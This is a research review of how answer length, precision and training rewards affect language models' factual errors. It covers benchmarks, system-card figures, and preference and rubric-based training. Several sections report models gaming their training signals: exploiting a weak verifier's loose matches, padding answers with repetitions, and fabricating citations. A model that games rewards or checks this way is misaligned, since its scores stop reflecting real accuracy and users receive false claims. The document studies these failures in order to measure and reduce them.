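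The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini did noticeably worse when told to be brief, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed about the same. All these models are now at least a year and a half old. Some of them coped well even then, so a short answer doesn't have to accept a false premise and can correct it in as few as five words, such as "She was never offered one."

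Zhao and colleagues mention another contrary result, by Yiyang Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. But Zhou and colleagues studied models that describe images, and counted as hallucinations objects that weren't in the picture. A model describing a photograph has the photograph as input. It may eventually run out of things to describe, but it doesn't depend on imperfectly learned facts the way a model does when it writes a biography without sources.

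These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the extra words. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the questions contained no mistakes to correct, so GPT-4o had to add further facts about a person or thing, and these were less reliable than the ones it had started with. In Phare, the model can use the extra space for a correction, which it often has good grounds to make. In both cases, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the added claims are more or less reliable than those in the short answer. A general instruction to be brief removes both the further facts and the corrections, so it can reduce the number of doubtful details and still make the answer to a misleading question worse.

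### The same facts, asked singly and in fives

Longer answers usually contain different facts from short ones. To test whether length affects the accuracy of a given fact, researchers need to compare the same facts in short and long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses a test called SLAQ to do this.

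SLAQ covers 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five factual questions about each topic, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each tested model answered all 3,000 questions one at a time, in a single sentence each. Separately, it answered 600 longer queries, each asking for the same five facts about a topic together. A Gemini model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

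The 16 models were small open ones, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most got 30–50% of the facts right in either format, but almost all did better when asked one question at a time. For nearly every model, 73–78% of facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and wrong in both was more common. In most of the remaining cases, the model got the fact right when asked for it alone and wrong in the longer answer.

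In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. But the figures by position come only from the longer answers, so some of the drop could have another cause. For instance, if o3-mini tended to start with the easiest question about each topic, accuracy would fall along the list even if the model answered each question separately.

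The researchers also found an effect they call momentum. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next one was correct was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong facts in a row, the chance that the next one was correct was 24%, compared with 45%. They interpret this as errors and successes reinforcing themselves. That interpretation seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that errors hardly spread.

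But the same pattern can arise even if no fact affects another. For example, a model might be asked about equal numbers of famous and obscure topics, and get 60% of facts right on the famous ones and 20% on the obscure ones, regardless of what it has just written. If its first four facts are correct, the topic is almost certainly famous, so the fifth has about a 60% chance of being correct. If three facts in a row are wrong, the topic is probably obscure, and the next has about a 24% chance. These invented figures are close to the real ones. Zhao and colleagues' autocorrelation avoids this problem because it compares each claim with the average for its own answer.

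The facts are identical in both formats, so the overall gap between them is harder to explain away. Facts exhaustion can't account for it either, because the model doesn't choose which facts to include and so can't start with the ones it knows best. Small models, then, seem less likely to get a fact right simply because it is part of a longer answer. GPT-4o showed no such effect when Zhao and colleagues varied the text before the career section. That may be because it is much more capable, or because it had one task at a time rather than five questions to keep track of. Neither experiment tested a large model on SLAQ's kind of query, so both explanations remain possible.

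### Error rates from 2025 and 2026

Developers' system cards contain more recent error rates, but these compare different models and so can't isolate the effect of length.

OpenAI's o3 made more true claims than o1, but also more false ones. In one of OpenAI's tests in 2025, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, twice o1's rate, Candid.Technology reported. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

The chart that OpenAI released with GPT-5 a few months later lets readers calculate the number of false claims per answer. If a share e of all claims is false and an answer has C correct claims, it has C × e / (1 − e) false claims.

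| Model | Correct claims per answer | Share of claims that are false | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard version | 5.9 | 9.6% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 12.9% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 7.2 | 4.5% | 0.34 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 12.7% | 1.12 |

Across these four models, the number of claims is a poor predictor of the error rate. The standard version of GPT-5 made the fewest correct claims per answer, but a larger share of its claims was false than in the reasoning version, which made more correct claims. Differences between models can easily hide an effect of the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

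Claim-level figures from 2026 are patchy. In April, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor both by claim and by answer. Its July card for GPT-5.6 has no claim-level comparison, but gives the share of answers with any error and how often the model repeats the specific mistake that a user had flagged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these measures than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous generation, especially at settings that leave it little time to reason.

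OpenAI has continued to report errors both by claim and by answer for the everyday models in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) does so for three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI used the same sets for the August update. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, cut error rates by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

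The choice of measure matters because a model can reduce the share of its answers that contain an error just by writing less. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. OpenAI's models have been giving shorter answers, at least to health questions. On HealthBench, which grades such answers against rubrics, GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters per answer and July's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764, or 24% fewer. OpenAI found that a slightly smaller share of answers contained errors with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the flagged conversations were also shorter, that improvement could have come from length alone. This is less of a concern for GPT-6 Astra, whose HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

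Anthropic's published results mostly concern short questions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without looking anything up. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention, so the test doesn't measure the error rate per claim. Opus 5 scored 11% higher on accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions. This suggests that about 35% of the additional answers were wrong, although Opus 5 may also have changed some answers that Opus 4.8 gave.

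Anthropic describes a similar result for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, and ended with a slightly lower net score. Neither result concerns answer length, but attempting more questions and adding more claims to an answer both provide more information at a higher risk of error. The result depends on how accurate the extra attempts or claims are.

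None of these tests of factual accuracy holds answer length constant, and neither do the long-form comparisons from 2026. The models that Amatya and colleagues tested ranged from ones that wrote full biographies to one that often gave a single word. OpenAI does adjust its HealthBench scores for length. It runs several of its models at different verbosity settings, measures how much the score rises with length, then subtracts a penalty for answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds a bonus for shorter ones. Checking the claims in the answers from those runs would show how many errors each model adds as it writes more, but in its system cards OpenAI applies the method only to health scores.

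## Do models give more precise answers than their knowledge supports?

A model can also lose accuracy without giving a longer answer, by stating an exact date when it can only produce the year reliably. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* gives an example from December 2023. Over several attempts, ChatGPT gave the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, as 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right in each answer.

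Most tests of factual knowledge accept only the most specific answer, so a model that had answered "1958" would have failed too. The paper introduces a test, GRANOLA QA, that lists several correct answers to each question, from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. Google researchers took 12,452 questions from an existing collection and had PaLM 2-L, a Google model, write the less specific answers using short Wikidata descriptions. They checked 358 of the answers by hand and found them all correct, although a few were trivial, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a singer.

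PaLM 2-L answered 49.5% of the questions correctly at the finest level of detail. Counting coarser correct answers raised its accuracy to 55.1%. So about 90% of its correct answers were at the finest level, and it seldom gave a coarse answer.

That small rise doesn't measure how much coarse knowledge the model has, because a wrong town in Essex gets no credit for being in England. To measure that knowledge, the researchers used a method called DRAG, which samples several answers to each question and has a model write down what they have in common. With DRAG, counting coarser answers added nearly 20 points. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, the share of answers that were coarse but correct rose from about 5% to 20%.

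The difference was largest for obscure subjects. As the subjects' Wikipedia pages became less popular, accuracy at the finest level of detail fell steeply, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail flattened out. The models seem to have some knowledge of rare people and places, but it is less detailed than their default answers imply. The researchers acknowledge that some of this apparent knowledge may be guesswork. For example, a model can infer "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, but not the city.

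PaLM 2 was released in 2023, but newer models behave similarly with dates. When Ellinger and Groh replaced every more specific date with just the year, accuracy rose from 50.00% to 83.33% for Gemma 4 31B and from 61.01% to 83.96% for Qwen3.5-9B. For birth and death places, the results were less consistent. Giving only the country raised Qwen's accuracy from 40.16% to 61.02%, but when Ellinger and Groh weighed the information in the answers against the errors, Gemma's answers scored best overall with the city kept.

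### Why rare particulars fail first

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors in such details. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text and becomes what is called a base model. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help it work out another person's.

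Suppose the training text contains only ten statements of a birthday: six about Albert Einstein, two about Marie Curie, one about the invented botanist Ilse Marwede and one about a colleague of hers. Two of the ten are about someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Removing one statement at random therefore has a 20% chance of removing the text's only record of someone's birthday.

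The singleton rate therefore estimates how often a new statement from the same source would concern a birthday the model has never seen. For those people the model can only guess among 365 dates, and it will almost always be wrong. A base model that states birthdays as freely as its training text does should get about 20% of them wrong. The birthdays it saw once are used only to estimate this error rate, and it may well have memorised Marwede's.

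The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With ten examples the bound is useless. With 100 million, the second and third terms together subtract only about two points, which leaves 18% minus δ. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because the text is full of stated birthdays.

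Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests why a model would be less reliable about the day someone was born than about the century, though they don't compare precise and coarse claims here. The argument applies to facts that can't be inferred from other facts. A model that has never seen Marwede's birth date might still infer the century from the people she worked with or the journals she wrote for.

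The argument also leaves some false details unexplained. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which makes an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. Their example was references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing.

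### Why a guess beats a blank

The further training that developers give base models before release could teach them to leave out what they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such omissions. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or a blank scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than a blank.

The same scoring favours precision. Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Someone who knows only the season has roughly a 1 in 91 chance of guessing the right day, while "Sometime in autumn" scores nothing if the test requires a day. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair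 answer with false details. Some grading instructions also favour detail explicitly. Goren and colleagues cite earlier work on factual questions in which researchers told both human raters and LLM judges to prefer more specific answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and shows that accuracy alone can hide differences between them.

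| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, and wrong nearly three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If its chance of being right is p, an answer has an expected score of

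p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. At t = 0.5 it costs one, and on that scale o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and recommends converting existing benchmarks to them.

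The theory classes every answer as right, wrong or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is incomplete and that a model can also signal uncertainty by omitting details. Their proposal would discourage guessing the exact day, but it doesn't set a score for a less precise answer such as "sometime in autumn".

### Are incentives really the cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the cause is the architecture. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, must always produce a next piece of text. In their view, it has no internal record of what it knows, and a low probability means only that a phrase has little precedent in the training data. They argue that rewards could make such a model write "I don't know" more often, but it would have no basis for deciding when. As evidence, they tested an external program, the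 Licensing Oracle, which checks proposed answers against a structured set of facts and blocks those that fail. It stopped every false answer in the tests.

Kalai and colleagues agree that base models make errors, and their proof doesn't depend on the transformer. The dispute is mainly about what later training can do. The Oracle experiments show that an external check works, but they don't rule out a usable signal inside the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

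The SimpleQA figures also suggest that models can tell to some extent when to abstain. GPT-5-thinking-mini skipped 52% of the questions and got 22% of the total right. If o4-mini had skipped that many at random, it would have got about 12% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini may simply know more, but it would be unlikely to do this well if it abstained at random, so it seems to have skipped mostly questions that it would have got wrong. This ability is imperfect, because a model can also confidently repeat the same false association every time.

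It is less certain whether incentives cause the false details. The closest experiment concerns citations, which add claims to an answer rather than make its existing claims more precise. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% after further training. In the further-trained models, asking for citations raised the rate sharply, and much more than asking for an answer of similar length did.

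This fits the incentive account, but before running the experiment Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Models might also supply citations on request, real or not, simply because they had learned to follow instructions. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

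### Measuring precision without a reference answer

GRANOLA QA works only for questions with a prepared list of answers. Granuscore, the measure by Ellinger and colleagues, rates the granularity of any text, whether or not it is true. It uses a model that places words and phrases in a space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. It measures each phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference points. A second program, trained on GRANOLA's ordered answers, turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more specific text. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.60.

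On GRANOLA answers it had not seen in training, Granuscore correctly ordered 89.03% of pairs from the same question and 83.76% of pairs across all questions. Ellinger and colleagues then applied it to five open models' answers to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Average Granuscore | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
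|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Difference | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Wrong answers were more specific than correct ones, but this may not mean that models were overreaching, because the reference answers show that the questions they got wrong also called for much more specific answers. Relative to what the question required, wrong answers were less specific than correct ones. That comparison is not very reliable either, because a model may answer in a full sentence, whose general words make it less specific on average, while a reference answer is often just a name.

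These results are therefore better evidence that precise questions are hard than that models choose too much precision. Ellinger and colleagues conclude that models often match the level of detail a question implies, however confident they are. The difference between the two scores also only weakly predicted whether a particular answer had failed, with an AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

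Granuscore depends on WordNet, a general dictionary of concepts, so it may misjudge specialised subjects. Its training data is also inconsistent, because whether a term like "England" counts as coarse depends on the question. In Ellinger and Groh's comparison, a simple word count matched human judgements better than Granuscore did.

### Training models to be more informative

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) begin *InFact* with the opposite complaint, that models often give less detail than they know. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu or even the hospital. They suggest that this happens because "Obama" and "United States" often appear together in the training text. This is compatible with the GRANOLA results, since the same model can be too vague about Obama and too precise about Bils.

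Their training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a question and then trains on a better response. If its answer was correct but coarse, the better response is a more informative one. If its answer was wrong, the better response is "I don't know". In the second stage, the model learns to prefer answers with a higher reward:

- 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, where level 1 is the most informative
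- 0 for abstaining
- −1 for a wrong answer

The penalty changes which answer is best. Suppose a model's evidence makes it 90% probable that Marwede was born in Germany (level 2) and 72% probable that she was born in Leipzig (level 1).

| Expected score | "Leipzig" | "Germany" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the city counts, no penalty | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| InFact's levels, no penalty | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0 |
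| InFact's levels, −1 if wrong | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0 |

Without a penalty, naming the city is the better answer whenever the probability that it is Leipzig, given that the country is Germany, is above 71%. The penalty raises that threshold to 85%. The probability here is 80%, so the penalty makes the country the better answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained several small open models on 3,000 questions and tested them on other question sets. The results below for Llama 3.1 8B follow from their figures for precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). "Detail only" is a comparison model trained on the most informative correct answers, without the reward.

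| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Detail only | 54.7% | 45.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | InFact | 47.2% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| PopQA | Original | 38.5% | 61.5% | 0% |
| PopQA | Detail only | 37.1% | 62.9% | 0% |
| PopQA | InFact | 35.9% | 18.9% | 45.2% |

InFact is more factual on these tests because it abstains. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than before and less than half as many wrong ones. Training on detail alone changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. This is some evidence that detailed training examples don't make a model less accurate, but the examples were few and all correct. Cohen and colleagues didn't test their reward without the penalty, which would have isolated the penalty's effect.

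InFact also made answers more informative. On GRANOLA QA, the model's informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2, although the score counts abstentions and errors as zero. Training on detail alone raised it to 58.0, so part of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer scores well on the test. It is also unclear how much of the training rewarded more precise claims. Two thirds of the training questions came from collections in which a more informative answer is a longer list, so those questions rewarded making more claims.

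The penalty didn't remove every side effect of rewarding detail. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 84% of them, the original model had also been wrong, and another 3% were abstentions that the researchers' program had failed to recognise. In the remaining 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and the researchers suspect the trained model had learned to treat length itself as informative.

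## Does training reward detail more than accuracy?

Training often rewards detail more than accuracy. Developers train a chatbot by scoring its answers, and many scoring methods add points for what an answer includes but deduct few for what it gets wrong. With a different scoring method, though, researchers have trained a model to state more correct facts and fewer wrong ones.

### From specific replies to long ones

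Google treated specificity as a virtue in its early chatbot projects. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced the chatbot Meena, raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. Chatbots with more specific replies were also rated as more human (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). Making sense was an even better predictor (R² = 0.99).

"Specific" here meant that a reply fitted the conversation. *LaMDA* (2022) reprints the rating instructions for a later Google model, under which a reply was unspecific if it "could be used in dozens of different contexts". Google also told these raters to mark a reply as not making sense if anything in it seemed factually wrong. So the guidelines discouraged bland replies, but they didn't require exact dates or reward errors that raters noticed.

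Later chatbots learned from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

Both methods make answers longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this to the preference data, citing *A Long Way to Go* (2023) for the finding that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The difference in length can be small. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But training repeatedly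 adjusts the model towards higher reward, so even a slight preference for length may have a large effect.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Beforehand, these people had rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, second only to helpfulness. Yet their ratings of the answers were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with measures of the qualities they had said they wanted. The researchers calculated those measures from the wording of the answers and didn't check the facts, so the study doesn't establish that people preferred length to truth. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback also gave length less weight in their ratings.

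A preference for length also differs from a preference for precise claims. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague answers full of broad claims more than people did. *OffsetBias* (2024), however, describes a "concreteness bias", in which models that judge answers give more credence to citations, numbers and technical terms. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for this bias separately, using pairs in which neither answer is more than twice as long as the other. A reward model could have both tendencies and favour an answer that covers many topics vaguely and adds a few impressive figures.

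Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some state-of-the-art ones penalised them. Removing one bias can also lead training to favour another feature that tends to accompany good answers, as *Reward Bias Substitution* describes.

### Learning to imitate knowledge the model lacks

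Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLAME* that standard training leads to more false claims because its reward often favours longer and more detailed answers. They found that the source of the example answers is another cause.

In a pilot study, researchers trained the open model Llama 2 7B to write biographies and counted the claims with FActScore. The model had written both sets of training examples itself, one from memory and the other with the help of retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate.

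| Llama 2 7B | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Original model, with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Trained to imitate biographies written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Trained to imitate biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Then trained with DPO to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
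| Then trained with DPO to prefer biographies written with documents | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

Before DPO, the last model had been trained to imitate biographies written with documents. It had no documents at test time. DPO added about 10 claims to its answers, but the number of unsupported claims rose by 11 and the number of supported ones fell slightly. Lin and colleagues suggest that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, so training encouraged it to state unfamiliar information.

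FLAME, the proposed remedy, first uses a language model to identify instructions that call for facts. For those instructions, the model being trained learns from its own answers instead of human-written ones. It then also trains on pairs of its answers in which the preferred one has the higher share of correct facts. FLAME raised Llama 2 70B's FActScore by 5.6 points compared with standard training. On general instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of the model given standard training 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the model less helpful overall. The model tended to give less detail on unfamiliar subjects.

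### Rubrics that list what to include

For mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right and reward the model accordingly. Open questions have no such check, so researchers now often use rubrics. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each question comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a language model called the verifier decides which of them an answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

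R = Σ w(k) × s(k) / Σ w(k)

Here w(k) is the weight of criterion k, and s(k) is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric can also give negative weights to undesirable properties, and an answer then earns the credit by avoiding them. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

A hypothetical rubric scores answers to the question "Who was Ilse Marwede?" A short answer says she was born in Leipzig and studied mosses. A long answer adds two of her publications and five invented details.

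| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that she studied mosses | 4 | Met | Met |
| Names at least two of her publications | 3 | Not met | Met |
| States that she was born in Leipzig | 2 | Met | Met |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.9** |

The long answer gets the higher reward. Its first false detail lowers the reward by 0.1, and the other four don't lower it further because the answer has already failed the only criterion about accuracy.

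Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that real rubrics are similarly lopsided. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Only 3.6% of the weight was on criteria that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct.

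The largest group of criteria, with 49.4% of the weight, requires a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A careful verifier won't accept a false detail as meeting such a criterion, so these rubrics reward correct facts. But a wrong guess usually scores no lower than saying nothing, as on the short-answer tests that encourage models to guess.

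### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

To test how such rubrics affect training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. They ran each experiment once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

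With the weak verifier, the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. In the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit early in training, and 65% by the end. The stronger verifier made fewer such mistakes (15–21%), with no upward trend. Across all runs, 29.4% of wrongly credited criteria involved a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim.

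*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On difficult medical questions, the model's score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%, while its score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the same rubrics, peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline. Late in training, it raised the score from Claude, the stronger judge, by 2 points on medical questions and 7 points on science questions. This method makes it harder for a model to exploit errors that a judge misses, but it doesn't add a penalty for false claims that the rubric doesn't cover.

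Mahmoud and colleagues found that a good verifier wasn't enough either. They compared the original model to the medical model trained with the stronger verifier. Three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

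The factual correctness score is based on the number of errors, so it can drop without a larger share of claims being false. A score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a score of 3 means three or four. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so the score would have fallen even if the error rate had stayed the same. The judges also had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it helps explain why they preferred the original so often.

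The researchers also extracted claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They compared each answer with the average for its prompt to control for differences in difficulty. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect ones (0.204). Meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the error rate (−0.008), so the model seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall.

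These are only correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't conclude that the rubric's structure caused the errors. They ran each training setup once. The trained model also met slightly more of the few criteria that require verified correctness (39.1%, compared with 36.2% before training), which complicates their explanation.

### Changing the weights directly

A more direct test is to train the same model several times and change only how much coverage and accuracy count toward the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-14B in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. For each question, they had the original model write eight answers, then made a checklist of the important claims in them that Wikipedia supported.

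The checklist reward measures how many of the listed facts an answer covers and penalises the answer for contradicting them. A separate truthfulness reward averages the scores that a small model, trained to recognise true claims, gives to all the claims in the answer. Every version also penalises excessive length and adds a small reward for general quality. The table gives results for LongFact and for Factory, a set of harder questions that people have verified. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

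| Reward | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.4% | 68.5% | – | 31.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The checklist reward increased coverage and slightly reduced precision on LongFact. Precision fell more on Factory, where the model had less knowledge of the topics. Checking for contradictions wasn't enough to prevent this, because the check applies only to facts on the list. A false claim about anything else lowers the reward only if it makes the answer too long.

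On Factory, the judge usually preferred the model whose precision had fallen and seldom the one whose precision had risen by almost 18 points. If a developer used this judge's preferences as the reward, training would probably also favour coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, explicitly told to count false claims, reached the opposite kind of verdict.

But coverage and accuracy don't always conflict. When truthfulness had half the weight, the model covered more facts than the original and was more accurate on both sets of questions.

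### Adding precision to a rubric

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, made a similar change to rubric-based training with a reward called FORK. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, since it measures how much of the wanted content an answer includes, and combine it with a measure of precision:

precision P = (number of sentences that are both necessary and correct) / (number of sentences)

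reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

R is the rubric score from the earlier formula, and β sets the balance between precision and recall. At β = 1 the reward is the ordinary harmonic mean, as in F1@K, and higher values give more weight to recall. Because the mean is harmonic, a model can't make up for very poor precision by covering more criteria.

To decide whether a sentence is necessary, a language model matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences matched to it. If five sentences repeat the same fact, each gets a fifth of a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer.

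FORK's precision is stricter than factual precision because unnecessary sentences lower it even when they are true. An answer with ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, scores 80%. Adding ten true but unnecessary sentences lowers the score to 40%, even though it introduces no errors.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues, but with a different verifier. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for the comparisons without a rubric.

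| Medical questions | Original model | Standard rubric reward | FORK (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 22.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Precision (necessary and correct) | 46.6% | 25.5% | 53.2% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |
| Completeness (1–7) | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness (1–7) | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness (1–7) | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Win rate against original | – | 3.1% | 68.0% |

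The standard reward almost halved precision, but padding could account for much of that drop. In one example, the model answered a question about coughing, signed off, and then answered it again several times. The fall in the factual correctness rating from 4.90 to 3.77 is better evidence that errors increased.

FORK brought factual correctness back to roughly the original model's level. But its answers were 45% longer and the scale counts the number of errors, so the share of claims that were false may have fallen. FORK's advantage over the original model came mainly from better ratings for completeness and safety.

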